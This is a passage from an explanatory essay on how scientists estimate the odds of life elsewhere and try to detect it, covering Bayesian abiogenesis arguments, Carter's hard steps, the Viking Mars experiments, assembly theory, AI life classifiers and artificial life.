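Statisticians often call evidence "strong" above 10 to 1, and only the last row passes that threshold. That row depends on the age of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), which Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*. They used a molecular clock, which converts the differences between related genes into time, and set its speed with fossils and chemical traces of known age. Because the root of a family tree is hard to date this way, they chose five pairs of genes, each pair produced when a single gene was duplicated before LUCA lived. Each later branching of the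 tree of life then appears twice, once for each copy, and both appearances must have the same date. They dated LUCA to 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They also estimated that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, roughly as many as a modern bacterium, so life must have started earlier.

The molecular clock gives a date about 700 million years before the oldest generally accepted traces of life, and there is nothing that old to check it against. Moody and colleagues used the impact that formed the Moon as the upper limit on the date. Some earlier researchers used a much later limit because they thought a heavy meteorite bombardment about 3.8 billion years ago would have killed anything alive, but the evidence for that bombardment has weakened. The choice of date matters even within the published range. At 4.09 billion years, Kipping's formula gives odds of 8.4 to 1,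 which no longer count as "strong". Kipping warns that Moody and colleagues' best estimate may not survive scrutiny, but shows that if it does, the odds stay above 10 to 1 however long the Earth remains habitable.

Kipping's fast and slow hypotheses also leave out many rates in between. If life started on average once per billion years, nearly every planet like the Earth would eventually have it, but that rate fits neither hypothesis. In the 2020 paper, an average wait of 46 million years fitted the carbon evidence best, but a wait ten times as long fitted about half as well.

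Finding still older traces of life may not help much. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, found that an earlier start can add almost no information once it is much earlier than even the fastest plausible rate would predict. In the example with rates of 10 and 0.01, moving life's start ever closer to the first oceans would raise the odds from 9:1 to at most about 30:1. A start after only a thousand years would be very unlikely at either rate.

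Brewer and colleagues show that the formulas in this debate are compatible. The formulas differ in whether facts such as the present date count as known in advance or as part of the evidence. Brewer and colleagues' own version still doesn't rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

### Carter's hard steps

Kipping's 2020 paper also estimated how readily intelligence evolves, and found odds of about 3 to 2 that it would rarely appear again if the Earth's history were rerun. The physicist Brandon Carter had reached the same conclusion more confidently in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He started from the fact that humans appeared when the Earth was about five billion years old, while the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion. These two times are surprisingly close, given that one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics.

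Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if planets lasted for ever. If it took much less than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger, and he could think of no reason for a delay. If it took about as long as the Sun's lifetime, two unrelated processes would have to match, and he saw no reason why they should. If it took much longer, intelligence would never appear on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would have to appear before the star died, most likely fairly late. This last possibility would explain why we appeared when we did, so Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

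He traced this to "hard steps", events that evolution needed but that were unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter's 2007 preprint, explains the idea with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy if you have hundreds of throws, but with only a dozen it is a hard step.

If $n$ hard steps all happen within a fixed period, the last one happens on average $n/(n+1)$ of the way through, which is halfway for one step and two-thirds of the way for two. We arrived about halfway through the Sun's steady life, so in 1983 Carter inferred that there had been at least one hard step and probably no more than two. But later models suggest that the slowly brightening Sun will cause plants to die out in one to two billion years. On that estimate, we arrived 70 to 80% of the way through the available time, which fits three or four steps better.

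Hard steps should also be spread roughly evenly through time, however much they differ in difficulty, because an event that is very unlikely to happen at all is about equally likely to happen at any moment. This also explains the 0.10s in the table. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates as the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. On average these are 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

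Carter's argument doesn't say which steps were hard. Life might start easily and almost never get beyond microbes. But if he is right that there were several, Kipping's odds need adjusting, because Kipping treats everything between the first life and the first civilisation as a single random event. Suppose it took four hard steps instead, as on the list. The same calculation then gives a fast start of life odds of only about 5.6 to 1, even with LUCA at 4.2 billion years. When more unlikely things have to happen before the deadline, the first of them has to happen early. (The same selection effect complicates attempts to judge from evolution how hard it would be to build human-level AI.)

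### Whether the steps were hard

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They offer another explanation of the same facts, but don't claim to have refuted Carter.

An evolutionary step can look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. This matters because people usually identify a hard step by the fact that it happened only once, unlike the evolution of eyes, which happened dozens of times. All land plants and most algae inherited photosynthesis from one ancient cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that nothing similar had happened since. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three species of these photosynthetic amoebae are known, and if they had lived a billion years earlier and died out, no one would know about them.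 By one estimate from 1983, life itself could have started ten or more times and left only one surviving family.

An event can also happen only once because the first occurrence prevents another. The first organisms to photosynthesise may have filled the available niches and outcompeted any that evolved the ability later. The oxygen they released then destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had started, so life could hardly start that way again, even if it had been easy the first time.

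Mills and colleagues also suggest why there was a delay, which Carter couldn't explain. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the Earth's history, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need a little over half of today's level, judging by the permanent settlements at the highest altitudes. On these figures, the Earth has been reliably fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history, whereas Carter had treated it as suitable all along.

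This is a good answer to Carter's claim that nothing could have delayed our evolution, but it moves part of his puzzle from biology to geology. Oxygen took about four billion years to build up on a planet that will support plants for five to seven billion. If chemistry and volcanoes set the first time and the Sun sets the second, there is still no obvious reason for the two times to be so close. Perhaps the build-up usually takes much longer and the Earth was lucky, in which case there was a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that a geological version of Carter's model would survive if the rise of oxygen was improbable. But two unrelated times will sometimes be close by chance, and one coincidence is weak evidence that intelligence is rare in the universe.

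Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts. If there were no hard steps, planets like Earth should usually develop oxygen-rich atmospheres as they age. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step but the origin of life was not, many such planets should show signs of simple life, but very few should have much oxygen.

### What a second origin would change

Spiegel and Turner think a second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence than any date for the start of life on Earth, because we had to find ourselves on a planet with life but didn't have to find life on a neighbouring one. They consider the case of life starting independently on Mars within half a billion years. The probability of that is 0.99 if life starts at a rate of 10 times per billion years, and 0.005 if the rate is 0.01. The discovery would therefore favour the faster rate by about 200 to 1.

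Combined with the 9 to 1 from the Earth's early start, that makes nearly 1,900 to 1. The chemist who began at 1,000 to 1 against the fast rate, and still gave it only about 1% after considering the Earth, would now give it about 65%. The evidence is also no longer limited to 10 to 1. Martian life alone would favor the fast rate over a rate of one in a million per billion years by about two million to one.

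The calculation assumes the same rate for both planets and two separate origins, so Martian microbes related to us would not count. A second family of life on Earth would count as much as one on Mars, because our existence required only one origin.

If conditions on Mars were once as suitable for life as those on the early Earth, proof that Mars had always been lifeless would count against the fast rate by about 150 to 1. But such proof would be very hard to get, for Mars or for Europa.

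Some people would find a second origin of life worrying. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that some "Great Filter" must stop lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread across the galaxy, since we see none. If life turned out to start easily, the origin of life could not be the filter, and the filter would be more likely to lie in our future, perhaps as a disaster that destroys most civilisations. This worry assumes that the absence of visible civilisations is puzzling. Mills and colleagues report that most researchers who search for alien signals don't find it puzzling, because they have examined only a tiny part of the possible places and frequencies.

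If astronomers had to search a thousand planets around other stars to find one with life, that planet would be weaker evidence that life is common than life on Mars would be. Even at the slow rate of 0.01 per billion years, about five planets in a thousand would develop life within half a billion years. But a large survey would also count the planets with no sign of life, so astronomers could estimate the proportion that have it without relying on Earth's history. Chen and Kipping compared such a survey with older fossils and with laboratory experiments on the origin of life, and judged the survey the most direct way to measure how often life starts.

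## Looking for life without a definition of it

Astronomers can count the planets that have life only if they can recognise it, and they have no agreed definition of life. NASA faced this problem in 1976, when its two Viking landers reached Mars. The landers are still the only spacecraft to have tested another planet for living organisms (McKay, Quinn and Stoker, 2025, *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited*).

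### Three experiments and an oven

Each lander carried three biology experiments, and their designers had made different guesses about how Martian microbes might live.

The gas exchange experiment moistened soil, then soaked it in a nutrient broth and measured the gases above it, because organisms that feed change the air around them. The soil released oxygen as soon as it got damp. But soil first heated at 145 °C for three and a half hours still released about half as much. Few scientists could believe that a microbe had survived that heat, so a chemical reaction seemed the better explanation.

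The pyrolytic release experiment looked for organisms that take carbon out of the air, as plants do. It shone a lamp on soil in an atmosphere containing radioactive carbon, removed the atmosphere, and baked the soil to see whether any of that carbon had turned into organic matter. A little had, but some of it had turned in the dark, and heating the soil beforehand reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Norman Horowitz, who led the experiment, concluded that the cause was not biological, and laboratory work with iron oxides later gave similar results.

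The labelled release experiment, run by Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, was the one that looked positive, because soil fed with radioactive nutrients gave off radioactive gas. Soil that the lander had heated to 160 °C for three hours gave off none. Soil heated to about 50 °C gave off less than usual, and soil stored in the dark for 141 Martian days at 10 to 26 °C gave off none. A delicate organism might well behave like this. Levin said the experiment had met the established criteria for detecting living microbes, and he maintained until his death in 2021 that it had found them.

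Microbes should have produced more gas when the team added a second dose of nutrients. Instead, no new gas appeared, and about 30% of the gas already in the chamber disappeared.

Most of the Viking scientists gave more weight to a fourth instrument, the oven that found no organic molecules. Gerald Soffen, the mission's project scientist, had fought to keep it on board. According to the copy of NASA's Viking history at Solar Views, he could not have accepted life without organic matter, though he could have accepted the reverse.

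The apparent lack of organic molecules weakened the case for life, and not only because of a prejudice about what life is made of. Meteorites carry organic molecules to Mars, so even lifeless soil should contain some. If it contained none, something in the soil was probably destroying them. An oxidant could explain both the missing molecules and the gas. If it was strong enough to destroy organic molecules, it could also break down Levin's nutrients and release carbon dioxide, and heat could destroy it.

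### What perchlorate changed

In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found that Martian soil contains about 0.5% perchlorate, a salt of chlorine and oxygen. Perchlorate does little when cold, but in a hot oven it releases reactive oxygen, which burns organic matter. When Viking heated soil in its ovens, it had detected small amounts of chloromethane and dichloromethane, which the team attributed to contamination from Earth. In 2010 Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues showed that heating organic matter with perchlorate produces these compounds. The rover Curiosity has since found organic molecules in ancient lake mud at several parts per million. The soil Viking tested probably did contain organic matter, which was destroyed when the instrument heated it.

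That removed the main argument against Levin. But perchlorate also made the chemical explanation of his result much stronger, because cosmic rays slowly break perchlorate down. McKay and colleagues describe two products, oxygen and hypochlorite. The oxygen stays trapped in the soil until water or heat releases it, as the gas exchange experiment found. Hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach, attacks the kind of nutrients Levin used and releases carbon dioxide at about the speed he observed, and heat destroys it.

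McKay and colleagues list nine puzzling Viking results and think this chemistry can explain them all. One of the nine, the soil's loss of activity after 141 days in storage, has not been reproduced in a laboratory. They suggest that the hypochlorite was stable in the cold ground and slowly decomposed in the warmer lander. This is plausible, since its stability depends on humidity and other conditions that are poorly known for the stored soil, but nobody has confirmed it yet.

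The chemist Steven Benner, by contrast, thinks Viking "more likely than not" found about 1,000 microbes per gram of soil, David (2026) reports in *Did Viking 1 find life on Mars 50 years ago?* The oven could have missed roughly a thousand times that many. According to *Did the Viking missions discover life on Mars 50 years ago?*, he and his colleagues imagine bacteria that make oxygen by photosynthesis, store it while dormant at night, and use it when they reawaken, which would explain the oxygen that came out of the damp soil. In *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2026) call for a debate they consider half a century overdue.

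They have a fair complaint about textbooks that still cite the missing organic molecules. But their microbe is a weaker explanation than perchlorate, because they chose the microbe's traits after seeing the data. A later mission found perchlorate in the soil, and chemists can test how radiation affects it.

### Looking for anomalies

Cleland, who argues against defining life because there is no theory of it yet, draws a different lesson from Viking. In her view, both camps treated their criteria as enough to settle whether the soil was alive. Levin concluded that it was because it met his criteria, while his opponents concluded that it wasn't because it lacked organic molecules, and they looked for an oxidant to explain the results. Neither camp had expected the response to the second dose, and Cleland thinks this mixture of lifelike and unlifelike behaviour was the most interesting thing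 Viking found. She thinks scientists should have pursued biological and chemical explanations with equal effort.

Viking's designers flew three experiments to avoid relying on a single idea of life, but two of the three soaked the soil. Dirk Schulze-Makuch, an astrobiologist in Berlin, has suggested that this could have killed microbes adapted to extreme dryness, according to The Brighter Side of News' *50 years ago, did NASA’s Viking landers destroy the Martian life*. Ben Clark, a member of the original team, doubts that Viking found life, but says in The Indian Express' *Viking 1 at 50* that the nutrients may have been wrong for microbes that live on hydrogen or sulphate.

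Cleland's alternative is to look for things that resist classification. In 2006 she urged scientists to seek "systems that both resemble familiar life and differ from it in provocative ways" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2006). Researchers start with a list of tentative criteria for a particular place. The list includes features that biologists consider fundamental to life, and others that merely accompany it on Earth and rarely occur without it. Researchers then look for something that meets several of the criteria but fails others in unexpected ways. They study it closely and revise the list if the criteria prove misleading.

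Criteria for detecting life can change, as they did after studies of the Martian meteorite ALH84001. In 1996 a team led by David McKay reported that it contained tiny magnetite crystals, very pure and uniform in size. Some bacteria on Earth make similar crystals and use them as compasses. Other researchers then produced such crystals without life, under conditions the meteorite could have been exposed to. Most astrobiologists gave up the claim that life had made the crystals, but magnetite is still worth looking for if the criterion also requires other features, such as crystals lined up in chains as they are inside the bacteria.

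Cleland supports her method with cases in which biologists explained an anomaly away. A 1978 microbiology textbook noted that certain heat-loving "bacteria" had unusual fats in their membranes, and said that this was almost certainly due to convergent evolution. The organisms were archaea, which Carl Woese was then recognising as a separate domain of life. Around 1980 the chemist Thomas Cech found RNA cutting and rejoining itself with no protein present. Biologists believed that only proteins could do this, so his team assumed a protein had contaminated the sample and tried hard to remove it. They then put the problem aside, and more than a year passed before they considered that the RNA might be doing the work itself.

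These are good examples, but they are all successes. Cleland accepts that most puzzling findings lead to nothing new, so studying them closely also means spending time and money on the failures. She also says that nobody can assign a useful probability of life to a true anomaly. But a space agency with two anomalies and money for one mission has to choose which to investigate, and it can hardly do that without a rough estimate of the probabilities.

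### A shadow biosphere and an arsenic bacterium

Cleland has applied the same reasoning to Earth. In 2005 she and the biochemist Shelley Copley argued that microbes with a different chemistry, perhaps from a separate origin of life, could be living here unnoticed. She calls such microbes a shadow biosphere.

The argument depends on how microbiologists find microbes. Under a microscope most look like dots or rods, whatever their chemistry, and most species don't grow in a dish. So researchers usually look for genes. They add short pieces of DNA, called primers, that stick to sequences shared by known cells, and copy whatever lies between them. This method would miss a microbe with no DNA, and it can also miss microbes that have it. In 2002 Karl Stetter's group in Germany described *Nanoarchaeum equitans*, a tiny archaeon that lives attached to a larger one in hot vents near Iceland. It uses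 normal DNA, but the standard primers didn't fit its genes, and the group found it only because they saw it under a microscope.

To the objection that familiar life would have eaten or outcompeted any rival long ago, Cleland and Copley reply that microbial communities contain many rare species that survive alongside the common ones. Nobody has found any such rival, but that is weak evidence against it while the tools would miss it. Biologists who now sequence all the DNA in a sample would have a better chance of noticing something odd, provided that it used DNA. One of Cleland's candidates has since become less promising. It was desert varnish, a dark coating on desert rocks that contains then unexplained amounts of manganese. In 2021 Usha Lingappa and colleagues traced the manganese to cyanobacteria, which are a familiar form of life.

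The best-known claim of strange life on Earth came in December 2010. Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from the salty, arsenic-rich Mono Lake in California, could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. Arsenic sits just below phosphorus in the periodic table and forms similar compounds, but these are far less stable in water. By one estimate, a link in a DNA backbone made with arsenic would last less than a tenth of a second.

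The team had grown the cells with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphate, but the ingredients contained about 3 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity. In 2012 Tobias Erb and colleagues showed that the bacterium could grow on 1.7 micromoles per litre but not on less than 0.3, however much arsenic it had. Marshall Louis Reaves, Rosemary Redfield and colleagues purified the DNA more carefully and found no arsenic bound into it. GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic very well and is good at scavenging phosphorus. *Science* retracted the original paper in July 2025, over its authors' objections. The editors said that the experiments did not support the main conclusion, but they did not allege misconduct.

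Even if the claim had been right, GFAJ-1 would have shown that the chemistry of known life is more flexible than biologists thought, but it would not have been a second example of life. Its genes place it in a known family of bacteria, so it descends from the last universal common ancestor, like all other known life. The error was also an ordinary one, since impure ingredients and poorly washed DNA can spoil any search for life, however it approaches the question of what life is.

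### Signs that assume little about chemistry

Some researchers want to test for agnostic biosignatures, which are signs of life that don't depend on what the life is made of. One idea relies on the fact that life builds with a small set of parts. Christopher McKay, who worked on the Viking reanalysis, named it the Lego principle. Chemistry without life tends to produce a broad mixture in which simple molecules are the most common and left-handed and right-handed forms are about equally abundant. Life makes a few kinds of molecule in bulk and much less of their close relatives. Finding that pattern in a sample would suggest possible life even if no organism on Earth uses those molecules.

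The most discussed proposal is assembly theory, from the chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues. It gives every molecule an assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it if anything already built can be reused. The word BANANA, for example, can be built from single letters in four joins. N and A make NA, two copies of NA make NANA, adding an A at the front makes ANANA, and adding the B makes BANANA. Adding one letter at a time would take five joins.

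For molecules the starting pieces are chemical bonds. A straight chain of eight identical carbon–carbon bonds takes three joins, because the chain can double from one bond to two, then four, then eight. An irregular molecule of the same size takes more. In general, the index $a$ of a molecule with $N$ bonds lies in the range

$$\log_2 N \le a \le N - 1.$$

A high index therefore requires a molecule that is large and irregular. Chance might produce one such molecule, but it is unlikely to produce the same one thousands of times, so the theory also requires many identical copies. Researchers can estimate the index by breaking the molecules up in a mass spectrometer, because those with a higher index tend to produce more kinds of fragment.

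In 2021 Stuart Marshall, Cronin, Walker and colleagues measured a range of samples, including bacteria, yeast and an extract of the Murchison meteorite. Only material from living things gave an index above about 15, and they proposed this as a threshold for identifying life. All twenty standard amino acids fall below it, so a low index does not mean a sample is lifeless.

Critics have attacked both the threshold and the index. In 2024 Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated the index for clusters of atoms in certain minerals and found values well above 15 with no life involved. Defenders answer that these clusters are parts of crystals, not separate molecules detected in many copies. Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that the index is a version of an old idea, data compression, which also saves space by reusing repeated parts. They report that standard compression methods separate the living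 samples from the others at least as well. Cronin and Walker's group replies that compression does not correspond to the physical steps in making an object.

Zenil's criticism matters more for assembly theory's larger claims about evolution than for its use on a spacecraft, where a second working method would be welcome. Hazen's criticism applies to the search itself, because chemists found the threshold of 15 by testing samples from Earth and a few meteorites, and another planet's chemistry might exceed it without life. Cleland is also wary of agnostic tests. In Primordial Scoop's *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures*, she instead recommends her tentative criteria, which include features specific to life on Earth.

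### A classifier that was certain and wrong

Machine learning offers another way to avoid choosing a criterion by hand. A program is trained on data from many samples from living and non-living sources and learns to tell them apart. Recent programs of this kind reach accuracies of nearly 98% on chemical data from samples found or made on Earth, but it is unclear how well they would classify a sample unlike any of those.

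Nobody has extraterrestrial organisms on which to test AI life detection, so *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) used artificial ones from Avida, a virtual world in which short programs can copy themselves. Avida's language has 26 instructions, so there are 26⁹, or about 5.4 trillion, possible programs nine instructions long. Earlier researchers had checked all of them and found that exactly 36,171 can replicate, so the right answer is known for every program of that length.

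Gupta and Adami trained a neural network on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of random programs that can't replicate. It was 99.97% accurate on programs not used in training. It correctly identified all 3,618 replicators in the test and misclassified two of the 3,618 non-replicators.

They then tried to fool the network by taking an arbitrary program, changing one instruction at random, and keeping the change if it raised the network's confidence that the program could replicate. After 150 such trials, the network was on average practically 100% confident. They ran this search 1,560 times, and none of the resulting programs could replicate. Most were three or four changes away from the nearest real replicator. Six other kinds of classifier were also vulnerable, though one, a random forest, was harder to fool, and in some runs the search against it found real replicators.

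Nothing on Mars will have been selected to fool a classifier, which limits what the experiment proves. When Gupta and Adami changed programs at random, without selecting for confidence, the network's average peak confidence was only 19 to 29%. But the first test shows a problem that arises even without such selection. The network made two errors in 3,618, a rate of about 0.055%. Applied to all 5.4 trillion programs, that rate would give about three billion false alarms, or about 83,000 for each real replicator, though two errors are too few to fix the rate precisely. The network looked excellent because half of its test programs were replicators, whereas only about one in 150 million of all Avida programs is.

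The experiment also does little to address the N = 1 problem. More than 94% of the replicators belong to one cluster of similar programs, and Gupta and Adami split them at random between training and testing, so the network was trained on close relatives of nearly every replicator it was tested on. Training it on one family of replicators and testing it on another would be a closer analogy. Gupta and Adami also acknowledge that real instruments record chemical spectra instead of sequences, and that their result suggests a weakness in those methods but does not demonstrate it.

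### Explanations nobody has thought of

Researchers can also raise a false alarm by ruling out every non-living cause they have thought of when the real cause is one they haven't. Vickers and colleagues argue that this problem of unconceived alternatives has misled astrobiologists several times. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton found dark bands in the light from Mars and called plant life there "extremely likely". The bands came from heavy hydrogen in the Earth's atmosphere. In 2016 Allen Nutman and colleagues ruled out a non-living origin for layered structures in Greenland rock 3.7 billion years old, the second date in Kipping's table of odds. Two years later Abigail Allwood and colleagues explained the structures as rock deformed by heat and pressure. Nutman's team disagrees, but there is now a non-living explanation to consider.

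The difficulty shows up clearly in Bayes' rule. If $L$ is the hypothesis that life is present and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$P(L \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(E \mid L)\,P(L) + P(E \mid \text{no } L)\,P(\text{no } L)}.$$

Suppose life has a prior probability of 10% and would produce a certain signal half the time. Detecting the signal raises the probability of life to 98% if a lifeless planet would produce it one time in a thousand, but only to 36% if a lifeless planet would produce it one time in ten. Vickers and colleagues say that for most signals nobody can responsibly choose between such numbers, because research on how lifeless planets can produce similar signals has barely begun. Some astrobiologists want probabilities anyway. Amy Williams of the University of Florida, whom Drake interviewed, would like to put a probability on past life on Mars instead of answering yes or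 no.

In 2021, NASA scientists proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale for reporting such claims. It has seven levels, which a claim is supposed to pass through in order. Two claims from 2025 show how it works. In April, Nikku Madhusudhan's team in Cambridge reported possible dimethyl sulphide, or a related gas, on the exoplanet K2-18b. In September, the Perseverance team described a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. Its pale, dark-rimmed spots contain minerals that combine iron with phosphorus or sulphur, and the surrounding mudstone contains organic carbon. On Earth, microbes often produce such minerals when they use iron and sulphate to get energy from organic matter.

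| Level of the scale | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect a signal that life is known to produce | Disputed | Yes |
| 2. Rule out contamination | Not reached | Probably, since the minerals lie within Martian rock |
| 3. Show that life could produce it in that environment | Unclear, since the planet may have no ocean | Plausible, since the mud settled in water |
| 4. Make all known non-living sources implausible | No | No |
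| 5 to 7. Find independent signs, rule out later alternatives, confirm a prediction about the organisms | No | No |

The placings are a rough reading of the evidence and do not come from NASA. For K2-18b, the first step is already in doubt, because it is unclear whether dimethyl sulfide has been detected at all. Luis Welbanks and colleagues reanalysed the data with a longer list of candidate gases and found that others fitted about as well. Even a firm detection would be weak evidence of life, because chemists have found dimethyl sulfide in a comet and have made it in the laboratory from simple gases and ultraviolet light.

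The minerals in the Cheyava Falls rock are fairly well identified, but their cause is uncertain. Without life, turning sulphate into sulphide normally takes temperatures well above 100 °C, and the rock shows no sign of such heating. The iron chemistry is easier to explain without life, because some organic compounds can react with iron at low temperatures. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues, who published the finding, discuss such reactions and call the rock's spots a potential biosignature. *A Potential Martian Biosignature* (Tolley, 2025) covers the discovery on a site whose editor expects the finding to be as controversial as the Martian meteorite.

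Vickers and colleagues object mainly to level 4. Reaching it would justify great confidence if chemists had studied a signal for decades and excluded every non-living source, but almost none if they had only just started. The public can't tell from the number alone which is the case. Vickers and colleagues prefer the method of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates the strength of the evidence and the extent of agreement among experts, and combines the two into a phrase such as "medium confidence". Soon after an announcement, the right answer would often be that it is too early to say.

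This helps with the overconfidence of a single team, but researchers can all agree and still miss an idea that nobody in the field has had. Vickers and colleagues concede that the whole community might tend to be overconfident, and suggest bringing in more historians and philosophers.

Their advice is compatible with Cleland's, although they fear false discoveries and she fears missed ones. A strange rock can deserve a great deal of study long before anyone should announce a discovery. Both fears come from the same ignorance. An unfamiliar process that imitates life and an unfamiliar form of life would each be new to science, and Cleland thinks it is a mistake to treat only the second as extraordinary.

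### What astrobiologists thought in 2025

Within days of each announcement in 2025, Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, and his colleagues asked hundreds of astrobiologists whether scientists had probably found extraterrestrial life.

| Response | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, including strongly | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagree | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |

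Agreement more than doubled between the two cases but stayed low. Strong disagreement fell by 24 percentage points, which was the larger change. Vickers thinks one reason may be that a rover can examine a rock directly, while the evidence for K2-18b is faint starlight from another planetary system.

Because the statement says "probably", an astrobiologist who gave Cheyava Falls a 40% chance of recording life should disagree with it, even though 40% would be astonishingly high. A neutral answer could mean a probability near one half or a refusal to guess. The timing also fits poorly with the advice to wait until experts have had time to scrutinise a claim. These answers are first reactions, useful mainly as a check on headlines that said scientists were on the verge of finding life.

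### The rock that stayed on Mars

Perseverance has drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, and laboratories on Earth could test it in ways the rover can't. Microbes that turn sulphate into sulphide usually prefer the lighter form of sulphur, so precisely measuring the sulphur in the spots could help show whether microbes were involved. NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to fetch the rover's samples. By January 2025 a review had put the cost at up to $11 billion and the return as late as 2040, according to Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. NASA then looked at cheaper designs, estimated at $5.8 billion to $7.7 billion.

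In January 2026 Congress ended support for the existing programme and left $110 million for future Mars missions, including some of the technology the programme had been developing. Victoria Hamilton, who chairs a group that advises NASA on Mars, protested in *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project* that scientists were "on the cusp" of settling whether ancient Mars had life. By June the search was in limbo, according to *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars* (Grossman, 2026). *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA began a new effort in November to find ways to return the samples. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and to bring back rock from a different part of Mars by about 2031.

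## Artificial organisms and precautions against unseen ones

Researchers may be able to make a second example of life even if they can't find one. In 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the first workshop on artificial life, at Los Alamos, New Mexico. His *Artificial Life* starts from the N = 1 problem and argues that, because aliens are unlikely to turn up soon, "our only option is to try to create alternative life-forms ourselves". He wanted biologists to study "life-as-it-could-be", much as chemists had learned about chemistry by making compounds that don't occur in nature.

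His best precedent was the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s what a machine would need in order to reproduce. Suppose a machine can build anything it has instructions for, including itself. Its offspring still can't reproduce unless they get the instructions too. So the machine has to use the instructions in two ways, following them to build the offspring and copying them without following them. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

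### Programs that copy themselves

Thomas Ray wrote the first program in his virtual world, Tierra, by hand. It had 80 instructions. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length and reserves a block of memory of that size. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then releases the copy, which gets its own share of the processor's time. Tierra also makes occasional random changes to programs, and most of the altered programs fail. When memory fills up, Tierra deletes programs, usually the oldest, and the ones that copy themselves fastest leave the most descendants.

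Parasites soon appeared, although Ray had not written any. They had only about 45 instructions because they had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. Some of the longer programs then evolved resistance.

Avida works in a similar way, but experimenters can also reward a program with extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and his colleagues used it to study how evolution builds complicated functions. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when they didn't.

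### Too abstract or too concrete

Ray thinks his programs are alive. Cleland (2019), in the chapter *Artificial Life*, replies that artificial organisms are modelled too closely on known life to solve the N = 1 problem. She finds digital organisms and robots too abstract, and synthetic cells too concrete.

Tierra's programs count as alive only if we adopt an evolutionary definition of life, which is modelled on organisms on Earth, and ignore what the programs are made of. They are not alive under a metabolic definition, and no experiment inside Tierra could settle the disagreement between the two definitions. Tierra eventually stops producing new kinds of program, whereas life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years.

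Cleland thinks life is probably more like water than like a song. A song stays the same whether you hum it or play it on a piano. Water bursts a bottle in the freezer because of how its molecules bond, yet a programmer who knew no chemistry could make a simulated bottle burst in a simulated freezer. This is a good objection to treating a simulation as an example of life, but a weaker objection to learning from one, because the parasites in Ray's simulation evolved without his programming them.

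Robots so far don't build their own bodies. The engineer Hod Lipson uses a computer to evolve robot designs and a 3D printer to make them, and a person then adds the wiring and the battery. Cleland points out that the printer makes the robot, but nothing in the system makes the printer. An organism assembles itself and powers the process from the start.

Synthetic biologists work with real cells. In 2010 Craig Venter's team built a copy of one bacterium's genome from chemicals and put it into a related bacterium, which grew and divided normally. In 2016 they made a version with only 473 genes. But in both cases the membranes and protein-building machinery came from an existing cell. By 2016 a team at the Scripps Research Institute had also added an extra pair of letters to the DNA of *E. coli*, which the bacteria copied and passed on.

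*Cleland & Grinspoon response to Benner* (2022) compares this to rebuilding an old BMW with some plastic parts and new electronics. Nobody would call the result a new type of car. Cleland and Grinspoon concede that the comparison would not apply to a microbe built from scratch, with different molecules and a suitably different structure. Cleland doubts that chemists will build one without a theory of life, since a chemist who had never seen DNA would be unlikely to think of it.

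### What a made example can show

The best reply to Cleland is that an example can test a particular claim without being independent of known life in every other way. Benner started from DNA, but his twelve-letter genetic system still refutes the claim that genes can have only four letters. He also offers his theory of life as a guide to making synthetic life, so it can be tested without visiting another planet. If chemists built a system that met his three requirements and it never became more lifelike, the theory would be in doubt.

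This reply works for questions about what is possible but not for questions about what is typical, because people choose which organisms to make. Even making fifty kinds of artificial cell would not show how often life starts or which chemistry it usually ends up with. Cleland and Grinspoon accept that synthetic biology helps to map forms of life similar to our own, but they deny that it reveals how far the range of life extends beyond them. They seem to be right about that limit.

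### Quarantine for organisms nobody has found

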